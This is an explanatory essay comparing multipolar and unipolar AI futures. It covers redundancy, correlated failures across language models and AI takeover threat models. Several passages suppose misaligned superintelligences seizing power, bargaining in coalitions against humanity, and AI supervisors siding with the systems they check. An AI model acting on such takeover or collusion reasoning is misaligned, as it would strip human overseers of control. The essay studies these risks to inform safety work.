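# Many AI Systems or One: Redundancy, Competition and the Management of the Transition

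## What a multipolar AI future is

A multipolar AI future is one in which several independent actors hold advanced AI and none can overrule the rest, whereas in a unipolar future one actor can. Both terms come from the study of international relations, where the Cold War is called bipolar because the United States and the Soviet Union were the two main powers, and the 1990s are called unipolar because the United States had no equal. The distinction matters for AI because many researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Whoever first controls such a system, or the system itself if nobody controls it, might gain a greater lead than any earlier technology gave anyone. Researchers disagree about whether one such power or many would be safer, partly because they use the same words for different things.

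A pole is an actor strong enough that no other can overrule it. It may be a state, a company, an AI system or a coalition. A world is multipolar if it has several poles with separate goals and separate control, and unipolar if one pole can overrule everyone else. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead count superintelligences, and call an outcome unipolar if a single one shapes the future. That suits the case they have in mind, in which AIs seek power for themselves. It works less well where people stay in charge, since five superintelligences that all obeyed one world government would hardly make the world multipolar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a looser test in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a multipolar scenario is any situation in which no single agent takes over the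 world.

### Singletons and decisive advantages

The standard term for the unipolar end of the scale is "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

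That leaves room for very different regimes. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. The machine might enforce only a few background conditions and go almost unnoticed in daily life. Another example has no ruler, only a moral code whose followers must favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can check on one another, the holdouts do better by joining. All of these regimes can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that every party would rather avoid.

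A singleton therefore need not be a tyranny. Bostrom (2017), writing on openness in AI development, pointed out that many people can shape a singleton together, so a person can consistently want a singleton and oppose the capture of the future by a small group. The moral code also shows how a world of many powers could become unipolar without a conquest. Its followers could overrule anyone as a coalition, even though none of them could overrule the rest alone. A treaty among rivals would also make the world unipolar if its monitoring and penalties were strong enough to bind them all.

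A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence*. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on the history of the idea, finds a close precedent in the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war, but Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. The monopoly may not have been decisive. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant thought that a quick attack on Soviet cities could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated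 the world this way, a small group within it would have struggled to do so.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has a plausible political will to use it. Bostrom separates ability from willingness, which seems better because willingness can change in a day under a new government or owner, while the lead stays the same. A decisive strategic advantage is also hard to achieve. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may take far more than threatening to destroy it, so a world in which nobody holds such an advantage can still contain several actors able to ruin it.

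Whether the future is multipolar depends largely on how fast AI improves. If an AI goes from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, the first project to get there will have no equal. According to the same essay, large language models, today's kind of AI, will probably take months or years to improve that much, so several projects would be doing so at once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the length of a lead means little unless it is compared with the time the leader needs to mount an attack and the time the follower needs to mount a defence.

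### Five senses of "many AIs"

People who say that many AIs would be safer than one may mean many copies, many models, many developers, many states or many sets of goals. Copies are running instances of one trained model. Models are separately trained systems, which may have different faults. Developers are the organisations that train them, and states are the governments with authority over those organisations and their hardware. Goals are what the systems, or the people directing them, are trying to achieve. Having many of one implies very little about how many there are of the others.

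A world with many AIs can still be unipolar. If one company ran a million copies of a single model and could overrule everybody else, the world would be unipolar. The copies might divide up work, check one another's results and even disagree, but the owner could stop or retrain all of them, and a flaw that training put into one copy would be in the rest. The world would not become multipolar if the company lost control, because copies that shared an unintended goal would have a common reason to act together. Bostrom considered a setup in which one actor builds several different AIs to keep one another in check. He thought a single builder could balance their strengths better than a market would, though AIs from the same builder would probably be more alike and so more likely to fail together. Another disadvantage is that any AI whose goal differed from the builder's would not work purely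 in the builder's interest.

Competing owners can each run a copy of the same AI model. Open-weight models make this easy, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have adopted Chinese models on local servers. These firms are not poles and are hardly rivals, but hostile states could use a model in the same way. Each owner would set its own tasks and could shut down its own copy, and the developer could not recall copies from other people's machines. This arrangement is partly multipolar, because the owners have separate goals and control but share one design, so an error in the parameters would reach all of them at once. It would be less multipolar if the rivals rented the model on the developer's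 servers, because the developer could then cut any of them off.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If there is a single superintelligence, people have a ten per cent chance of a friendly power in charge. If there are many AIs, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be advocates for humanity, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider the better prospect. This reasoning holds only if the AIs' chances are independent. Ten separately made AIs would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one advocate, while ten copies of one AI would still have only a ten per cent chance.

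Even if the AIs have different goals, competition among them may not protect humans. Bostrom draws an analogy to modern humans, many of whom competed with one another, though their competition did little to help the other hominid species alive at the time.

### Where the world stands in late 2026

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025), a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised technology, places possible AI futures on a spectrum. At the unipolar extreme, one global authority controls a single superintelligent system and keeps order through strict surveillance and enforcement. At the multipolar extreme, a varied network of AI agents, people and hybrids of the two cooperates through shared norms, protocols and institutions. The intermediate cases include worlds where a few governments each run a nationalised AI project, and worlds where a wide range of companies,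 nonprofits and public-interest groups share AI initiatives.

How multipolar AI is today depends on what one counts. If one counts developers, several are near the top. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, leads the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* places OpenAI, Google and Meta between Fable 5.2 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Anthropic's lead is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, observes that Fable 5.2 is ahead only at its most expensive setting, and that one step down the leading models tie at 62.

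The gap between closed and open-weight models is easier to grasp in time than in points. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a related index and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. By that measure, on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures put China further behind. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests, and according to Tom's Hardware the gap could widen to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American firms make their models harder to imitate. The present lag is therefore somewhere between three and seven months, depending on the tests. These estimates cover only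 released models. Laboratories keep stronger ones to themselves, and Raschka cautions that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lead longer.

There are far fewer poles if we count by state. The leading closed models come from companies under one government, and most of the strongest open ones come from companies under another. A company that its government can close is not a pole in the strict sense, however good its model is. Computing power is even more concentrated, with 80,000 Hours putting the American total at roughly 16 times the Chinese total. Anyone can download an open model, but they would still need the chips to run a million copies of it, and Bostrom expected unequal computing power to matter more once everybody had the same algorithms.

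The world is multipolar now, as much because of older weapons as because of AI. Several rival states could already destroy one another with the weapons they have. Nobody knows whether a lead of a few months in AI could one day cancel that ability.

### The fears on each side

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists four fears about a world of several powers. Many actors could get AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberattack tools that could threaten civilisation. Some AI might attempt a takeover at any time, so the world would never become stable. Societies could get stuck in multipolar traps, where each actor's best choice leaves all of them worse off and none can stop alone. The United States might also lose a brief chance to lock in Enlightenment values worldwide before China catches up or sabotages the effort.

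Its list for a single power has seven entries:

- lock-in of values that much of humanity does not share
- stagnation, as large institutions drift from their purpose
- corruption, because a contest for supreme power favours the ruthless
- a single point of failure, which also attracts attack and extortion
- weaker defences against deceptive AI, since one organisation usually spends less on probing its systems for faults than a whole field of rivals does
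- pre-emptive strikes by states that see a takeover coming
- the historical record of unchecked rule, including totalitarianism and genocide

The post lists seven entries on one side and four on the other, but that count doesn't settle the question. It concludes only that multipolar paths deserve more study, and sketches a few. Some entries also seem misplaced. The entry on America's temporary chance is a reason to hurry towards a particular kind of unipolar world, and will worry only people who want that world. Pre-emptive strikes are a danger during the move to a single power, and that danger would end once the power was secure.

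Four arguments recur in these lists. The first is redundancy: if one system fails or turns against people, others remain to contain the damage and carry on. This holds only to the extent that the systems neither share the fault nor depend on something that could fail for all of them at once.

Competition may also discipline the powerful. Bostrom noted that a badly run state falls behind its neighbours and some of its people leave, and that these checks disappear if the bad government is the only one. But competition can also push developers to cut back on safety because their rivals do.

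A multipolar future also carries a risk of conflict. If some future weapon is cheap to build and very expensive to defend against, each additional independent owner raises the chance that somebody uses it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour multipolar outcomes on balance, but accept that humanity could become a civilian casualty of a war among AIs.

The last argument concerns the transition to advanced AI. Bostrom imagines a finished system that needs six more months of work before its makers can control it. In a close race, a team that does this work loses its lead to a less careful one. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with a passage in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applies the same reasoning to countries and limits any American slowdown to the length of the US lead over China. When Qian asked people in Washington how long a lead would be enough,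 none had a clear answer. Even if the world could live well with many powers, getting there might take more coordination than it has now.

### What "safer" compares

A claim that one arrangement is safer than another should specify which disasters it makes less likely, and at least four are relevant. Extinction is the death of everyone. Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive but never again with any real say over the future. Under tyranny, some people do have that say, and they rule the rest without restraint. The fourth is a poor long-run future, which may come about without a catastrophe at any identifiable date. Bostrom describes one in which competing owners create more and more digital workers until each works as hard as it can and earns only enough to cover its running costs, and no authority can protect the workers' welfare.

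An arrangement can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. If fifty governments hold a dangerous technology, a world tyranny is harder to establish, but an accident that causes human extinction is more likely. A competent world dictatorship might make such an accident less likely, but people would then live under tyranny. Humans could also lose their influence in a peaceful multipolar economy. In the scenario that *Superintelligence 17* summarises, cheap machine substitutes push wages down, perhaps below what a person needs to live, and the owners of capital receive all the income.

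The comparison must also hold other things equal. Bostrom allowed that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and worlds of many powers vary at least as much. Comparing a benevolent singleton with a multipolar war, or a world tyrant with a stable balance of decent states, assumes the answer. In a fair comparison, both worlds have rulers of the same average quality and AI that is equally well aligned, meaning equally reliable in pursuing the goals its designers or users intend. The comparison must also cover the same period in both worlds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if conflict among AIs were likely to persist, people might be safer gambling once on a single superintelligence being aligned.

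## Redundancy: when many systems are safer than one

Engineers call a machine redundant if it has extra parts so that it keeps working when one breaks. People who apply the idea to AI may have any of three benefits in mind. A backup can take over when a system fails. A second system can catch the first one's errors. And if the systems differ, at least one of them is more likely to be good.

A backup needs spare capacity and the ability to do the failed system's job. It works well when a system stops running. If a hospital's diagnostic AI goes offline, another company's model can take over its cases, and it hardly matters whether the two have similar values. A backup is much less useful against a system that keeps running and does harm, because starting a second system doesn't shut down the first.

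Error detection needs a checker that does not share the error. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, explain that a model is a poor critic of its own work because its criticism comes from the same training as its mistakes. If the training data left a gap about some chemical interaction, the critic will generally have the gap too. Outsiders do better, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that the public often finds faults in a newly released model that the developer's own testers missed, though a single dominant developer could also open its model to the public. If two systems disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't reveal which. Even a correct alarm helps only if someone can stop the faulty system.

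Variety helps because it gives people several separate tries. If each system has some chance of having good values or finding the right answer, having more systems makes it more likely that at least one will. But people must then be able to recognise the good system and follow it, unless it is strong enough to protect them by itself.

### Variety in problem-solving

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that deep intellectual breakthroughs usually come from groups whose members think differently, so AI developers should build teams of varied models instead of a single superintelligent one. A varied group tries more approaches and is slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few researchers kept the bacterial theory alive until decisive evidence arrived in the 1980s. A group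 can also divide caution and boldness among its members. Most engineers of the Wright brothers' day could stick to the evidence that powered flight was far off, while a few people bet against it.

The mathematical support comes from a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. It states conditions under which a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a group made up of the best individual solvers. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets the conditions. Four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Solver 1 can improve a to b and c to d. Solver 2 can only improve b to c, and solver 3 can only improve a to b. Solver 1 is the best on average, but any number of copies of it, starting from a, will get stuck at b. If solver 2 joins, it moves the group from b to c, and solver 1 then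 moves it to d. Variety alone is not enough, since solvers 2 and 3 together never get past c.

Romaniega objects that the theorem's result depends mostly on its assumptions. All the solvers must judge solutions by the same measure of value, and none may ever make a solution worse. Every imperfect solution must have a solver that can improve it, and the supply of copies of each solver must be unlimited. With assumptions that he considers more realistic, he proves a theorem in which ability outweighs diversity. The requirements of shared values and harmless solvers matter most for AI safety. They may hold for a research team working on one problem, but they fail for rival AIs with different goals, and a misaligned AI is by definition one that might make things worse. The theorem therefore adds very little support to the case for a world of competing powers.

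In experiments, teams of language models do benefit from diversity, at least on tasks with a common goal. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, ran small open models on seven benchmarks and found that two varied agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that teams chosen partly for making different mistakes outperformed teams chosen only for the quality of their members. But in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), mixing three model families raised the ceiling on a team's effective size only from about 1.7 agents to 2.9 on a set of hard mathematics problems.

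A team's performance also depends heavily on how it reaches its final answer. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared teams with a single strong model on 42 tasks. A varied team won 81 per cent of the comparisons when a panel of AI judges picked its best answer. The same team won about 50 per cent, no better than chance, when it took a majority vote, and only 18 per cent when another model blended its answers into one. A team of identical models won 51 per cent even with the judges, because its answers were too alike for the choice to matter. Some of the varied team's advantage came from using similar judges to pick the answers and to score them. The pattern held with fully independent judges, but the win rates fell by more than half.

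A laboratory can appoint a judge and discard the bad answers, but in a world of several powers nobody has that position, and a bad system keeps acting after the others have outvoted it. One company or one world government could also produce the variety that Singer and Garzino Demo want, since they suggest giving models different prompts, training data or basic designs. They prefer loosely connected groups for the boldest research, because a cautious manager at the top of a single hierarchy might stop an unlikely idea too early. That is a reason for a ruler to tolerate independent research, which a ruler might refuse to do, but it doesn't by itself justify having rival armies.

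### How many failures cause a disaster

Suppose there are ten AI systems, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing badly during the period that matters. Whether ten are safer than one depends on how many must fail to cause a disaster. If one failure is enough, avoiding disaster requires all ten to work safely, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The risk of disaster is therefore about 40 per cent, eight times the risk from a single system. If disaster requires at least six failures, the risk is about 3 in a million.

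| Failures needed for disaster | Risk with ten independent systems | Risk with ten copies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 5% |
| 6 | about 3 in a million | 5% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

With these numbers, ten independent systems are more dangerous than one if one or two failures are enough to cause a disaster, and safer if it takes three or more. In every row, ten copies that always fail together are as risky as one system. They lose the protection that independent systems give against disasters that need many failures, but avoid the extra danger when a single failure is enough.

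The very small numbers in the table depend on the failures being fully independent. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault striking all ten systems at once, the risk in the six-failure case would be at least one in a thousand, hundreds of times the figure in the table. Making each system more reliable is a more dependable way to reduce the risk. If a single failure is enough, ten systems are as safe as one system with a 5 per cent chance of failing only if each of the ten has about a 0.5 per cent chance.

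### Which rule fits which disaster

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI, notes that the argument for catastrophe depends partly on how much badly motivated AI there is and how easily it can cause destruction. The number of failures people can survive therefore varies with the danger.

An engineered pandemic comes closest to the case where one failure is enough. If one AI out of ten is willing to help somebody make a contagious pathogen, the refusal of the other nine doesn't prevent its release. They could still design tests and vaccines, which would reduce the deaths if they worked quickly enough. Each additional separately owned system adds to this kind of risk. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, five systems give a 23 per cent chance of at least one failure, and fifty give 92 per cent. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*,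 an essay on what happens if AIs do obey the people in charge of them, similarly suggests that humanity could survive several separately controlled superintelligences if there were only a handful, controlled by a few governments.

For an AI takeover, whether ten systems are safer than one depends on how evenly strength is spread among them. If one system has a decisive strategic advantage, its failure alone is enough, and the other nine offer no protection. If all ten are about equally strong, a single rebel faces nine opponents, and a takeover by force probably needs a coalition of six or more. The risk depends on the strength of the failed systems, not their number, so a system with most of the world's computing power could take over alone. The AIs don't need to conspire, either. Joe Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that humans could lose all their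 power to many misaligned systems that compete with one another, because what matters for humans is whether they still have a say.

A financial collapse falls between these cases. Banks lend to one another and hold similar assets, so the failure of a few can bring down the rest. If three failures out of ten were enough to start a collapse, the risk would be 1.2 per cent for independent systems and up to 5 per cent for systems that shared their errors. The larger figure is probably the better guide. Singer and Garzino Demo recall that nearly every major economic model failed to predict the 2008 crisis, because economists shared the same assumptions about market stability and the distribution of risk. Finance had many separate institutions at the time, but they shared errors almost as much as copies would.

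A bad value judgement may have no threshold. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) gives the example of people who ask an AI for happiness and are given drugs, like soma in *Brave New World*. Everyone suffers if that AI runs the world, but if it is one of many, its reach is limited and the others can help repair the damage. Suppose that each of ten AIs looks after a tenth of humanity and has an independent 5 per cent chance of making such a mistake. On average, 5 per cent of people will be harmed, the same as with a single AI. The chance that somebody is harmed rises from 5 to 40 per cent, but the chance that everybody is harmed falls from 5 per cent to almost nothing.

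Spreading the risk this way is usually better, because the people who escape the mistake can see what went wrong and help the others. The benefit is greater if the mistake would otherwise be permanent. The paper's safeguard, however, is a set of rules that humans and AIs agree on in advance, with AIs punishing or even eliminating any system that breaks them. That works only if the AIs willing to enforce the rules are together stronger than the rest.

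### The ten-per-cent thought experiment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment turns the question round and asks how many good systems people need. With a single superintelligence, people have one 10 per cent gamble, and *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the stakes: once one AI has crippled its rivals, the whole future depends on what that AI wants. The case for preferring many superintelligences has four premises:

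1. Each superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, however many there are.
2. The chances are independent and the population is large, so about a tenth of it will share those values.
3. A tenth is enough to protect people.
4. Conflict among the superintelligences doesn't destroy humanity anyway.

The fixed rate of 10 per cent is doubtful, but the argument can hold even if that rate is much too high. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a more varied population might be harder to align, because a method that works on one design may fail on another. But if one advocate among ten were enough to save humanity, each system's chance of being one could fall from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent before ten systems offered worse odds than one system at 10 per cent.

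Aligning a system may reduce its capability, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. If it does, a superintelligence that defeats all the others would be less likely than average to be aligned, which makes relying on that one system riskier. But the same tax would leave the aligned members of a large population with less than their share of the population's total strength.

The assumption of a large population matters more. If each system independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of five systems is aligned, and a 35 per cent chance that none of ten is. A 95 per cent chance of at least one advocate requires 29 systems, far more than the number of companies now near the front. With only a handful of superintelligences, people would still be gambling, though their odds would be better than 10 per cent if one advocate is all they need.

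People may need more than one aligned system to be safe. The chance of at least two among ten is 26 per cent, and the chance of at least three is 7 per cent, which is lower than the 10 per cent chance that a single system is aligned. If people were safe only with an aligned majority, the chance would be about 1 in 7,000. Adding more superintelligences doesn't solve this problem, because in a population of thousands the aligned share would be very close to a tenth, and people's safety would depend almost entirely on whether that share was enough.

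Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity needs a critical mass of aligned systems. If those systems were only a weak minority, they argue, humans could still have influence as part of a coalition, as small states do in international relations. This is plausible if the other systems are divided. If two hostile blocs held 46 and 44 per cent of the power, the aligned systems could give either one a majority by joining it with their 10 per cent, so both would have reason to offer humanity something. The aligned systems would have much less to bargain with if one bloc held 60 per cent.

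The other 90 per cent might also settle their differences. The essay *a common sense argument for mutually misaligned agis* argues that powerful parties who hate each other can still agree to exploit a weaker one, because they negotiate with each other faster and more often than the weaker party can negotiate with either. That is a serious problem for humans who try to play misaligned AIs off against one another. It is less serious in the ten-per-cent world, where humanity's advocates are also superintelligent and can join the negotiations. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that partly aligned AIs would naturally unite around humanity's interests, but that the misaligned ones could then form a coalition against them. The outcome would depend on how much the majority had to give up to leave people alone.

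The coalition reply also fits badly with the rest of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft. Their models of conflict assume that superintelligences will not bargain, because a leader could take a concession and attack later anyway. If agreements are that unreliable, neither humanity's advocates nor the misaligned majority can count on their allies. This doesn't show that the minority would lose, but it does make war more likely.

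Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make an exception to their conclusion for persistent conflict, which good values may not prevent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that capable, aligned agents with nearly identical objectives can still produce disastrous results together. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if even one agent has reason to seek a confrontation, some conflict is unavoidable. If so, one such agent is enough to start a conflict, and a population that is nine-tenths misaligned will almost certainly include one. How often such a conflict would kill everyone is a separate question.

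The risk of a fatal war builds up for as long as the rival systems remain, so how long the danger lasts matters as much as its size. Suppose that ten systems give humanity a 65 per cent chance of having an advocate, and that one advocate is enough in peacetime. If the chance of a war that kills everyone is 1 per cent a year, then after about 186 years humanity's overall chance of survival falls below the 10 per cent it would have with a single system. If the chance is 5 per cent a year, this takes about 37 years.

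## Whether different AI systems fail independently

Six of ten independent systems would almost never fail at once, but that protection disappears if one fault can affect several of them. Researchers have begun to measure how often separate AI systems fail together. Engineers faced the same problem decades earlier with sensors and aircraft controls, and their way of calculating it also applies to AI.

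A common-cause failure is one fault or event that makes several supposedly separate components fail. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* explains it with a root cause, the reason a component failed, and a coupling factor, the reason the same cause could affect the others. If damp air ruins the gas detectors in a production room, the damp is the root cause and the shared room is the coupling factor. The failures may be far apart in time. Looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities between components, such as a common design, program, maintenance crew or location.

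The most widely used calculation is the beta-factor model. Its one extra parameter, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting every component in the group. If three components each have a 5 per cent chance of failing, and they fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent. If β is 10 per cent, the probability that a shared cause disables all three is a tenth of 5 per cent, or 0.5 per cent. Each component also has about a 4.5 per cent chance of failing by itself, and the probability that all three do so is 0.045³, or about 0.009 per cent. The total probability that all three fail is then about 0.51 per cent, roughly forty times the figure for independent failures.

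Nearly all of that total comes from the shared cause, so adding components barely helps. Ten components would still all fail together about 0.5 per cent of the time.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component or none, so it cannot represent a fault that disables four AIs out of ten. But it gives a sense of scale. Rausand reports that a standard checklist for industrial safety equipment, with about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation and staff training, produces values of β between 0.5 and 10 per cent. The value for software could easily be higher, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes from the first day, whereas two valves of the same make wear out at different times.

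### Programs written by separate teams

One remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority's output. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, but engineers used it mostly for safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and people have started to experiment with the method again.

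*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

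Of the 27 programs, 23 handled more than 99.9 per cent of the cases correctly, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases, a tenth as many.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching alone doesn't explain them. Experience didn't prevent shared faults either. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several of them.

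Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Debugging may also catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, testing makes programs more reliable but their remaining faults more alike. The same could happen to AI developers who all use the same public tests, since their systems would all keep the faults those tests miss.

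The experiment covered a single task, and the longest program had about a thousand lines. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded only that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that the method was useless.

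### When extra components cause accidents

Redundancy can also cause harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might reduce security, and gave three reasons.

Sagan gives three reasons why redundancy can backfire. First, an extra component can bring down the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each guard added at a nuclear site might be working for the attackers. Second, people shirk when they expect others to do the job. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design critic Don Norman suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft.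 More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Third, people who feel protected take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

All three have likely counterparts in AI. As with engineered pandemics, each new system might be the one that helps an attacker. A developer who expects rival systems to catch dangerous outputs may test its own less carefully. A government that thinks it has backups may give AI a job it would otherwise keep for people.

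Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that Sagan's argument is a warning rather than a proof. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a twentieth of its current value. The force then quickly became almost perfectly effective and remained so beyond fifteen guards. No public data showed which assumption was closer to the truth. Bunn adds that a large force can require two people for every critical task, and that one traitor among twenty guards does less damage than one among five. A two-person rule for AI would need two systems that don't share a fault.

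### Shared mistakes among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined two public leaderboards that test models with multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have given 33 per cent. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

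Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, a pair's agreement on errors was about 5.5 percentage points higher when one model was more accurate by one standard deviation, and about 2 points higher when both models came from the same company. On Hugging Face, sharing a company mattered more than accuracy. The Helm result suggests that the models most worth having as backups may also be the most likely to share errors, which would make it hard to get both quality and variety.

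Shared errors also weaken supervision. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. AI systems might also side with the systems they are assigned to check.

In a job market simulated by Kim and colleagues, up to 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed their top quarter. With 20 firms, unrelated rankings would have left about 0.3 per cent of applicants without an interview, but about 20 per cent received none. That gap overstates the problem, because 20 perfect recruiters would also agree about who was unsuited to the job. Still, few firms would have interviewed an applicant whom the models underrated.

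Different companies' models also make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall in step. The correlation hardly changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data. Spiro puts the usual correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

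That comparison probably makes the models look too similar. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcomes. Two people who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that would have surprised anyone. The human figures also come from separate research that did not use the same 568 questions.

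### How many judges ten models are worth

A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. If N equally good judges make errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, then

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures the average's typical error. If N judges err independently, the variance of their average is one judge's variance divided by N. A correlation of ρ between their errors multiplies this by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, because the shared part of the errors doesn't cancel out. N_eff is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise. It equals N when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated.

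*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this to markets in which AI agents bet on answers and the price serves as the group's forecast. Across four families of small open models, copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, which makes ten copies equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent judges. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2.

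Adding agents doesn't solve the problem, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ however many judges there are.

| Group | Error correlation | Effective number for ten judges | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Models from different families (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Human forecasters, high estimate (Spiro) | 0.30 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
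| Human forecasters, low estimate (Spiro) | 0.10 | 5.3 | 10 |

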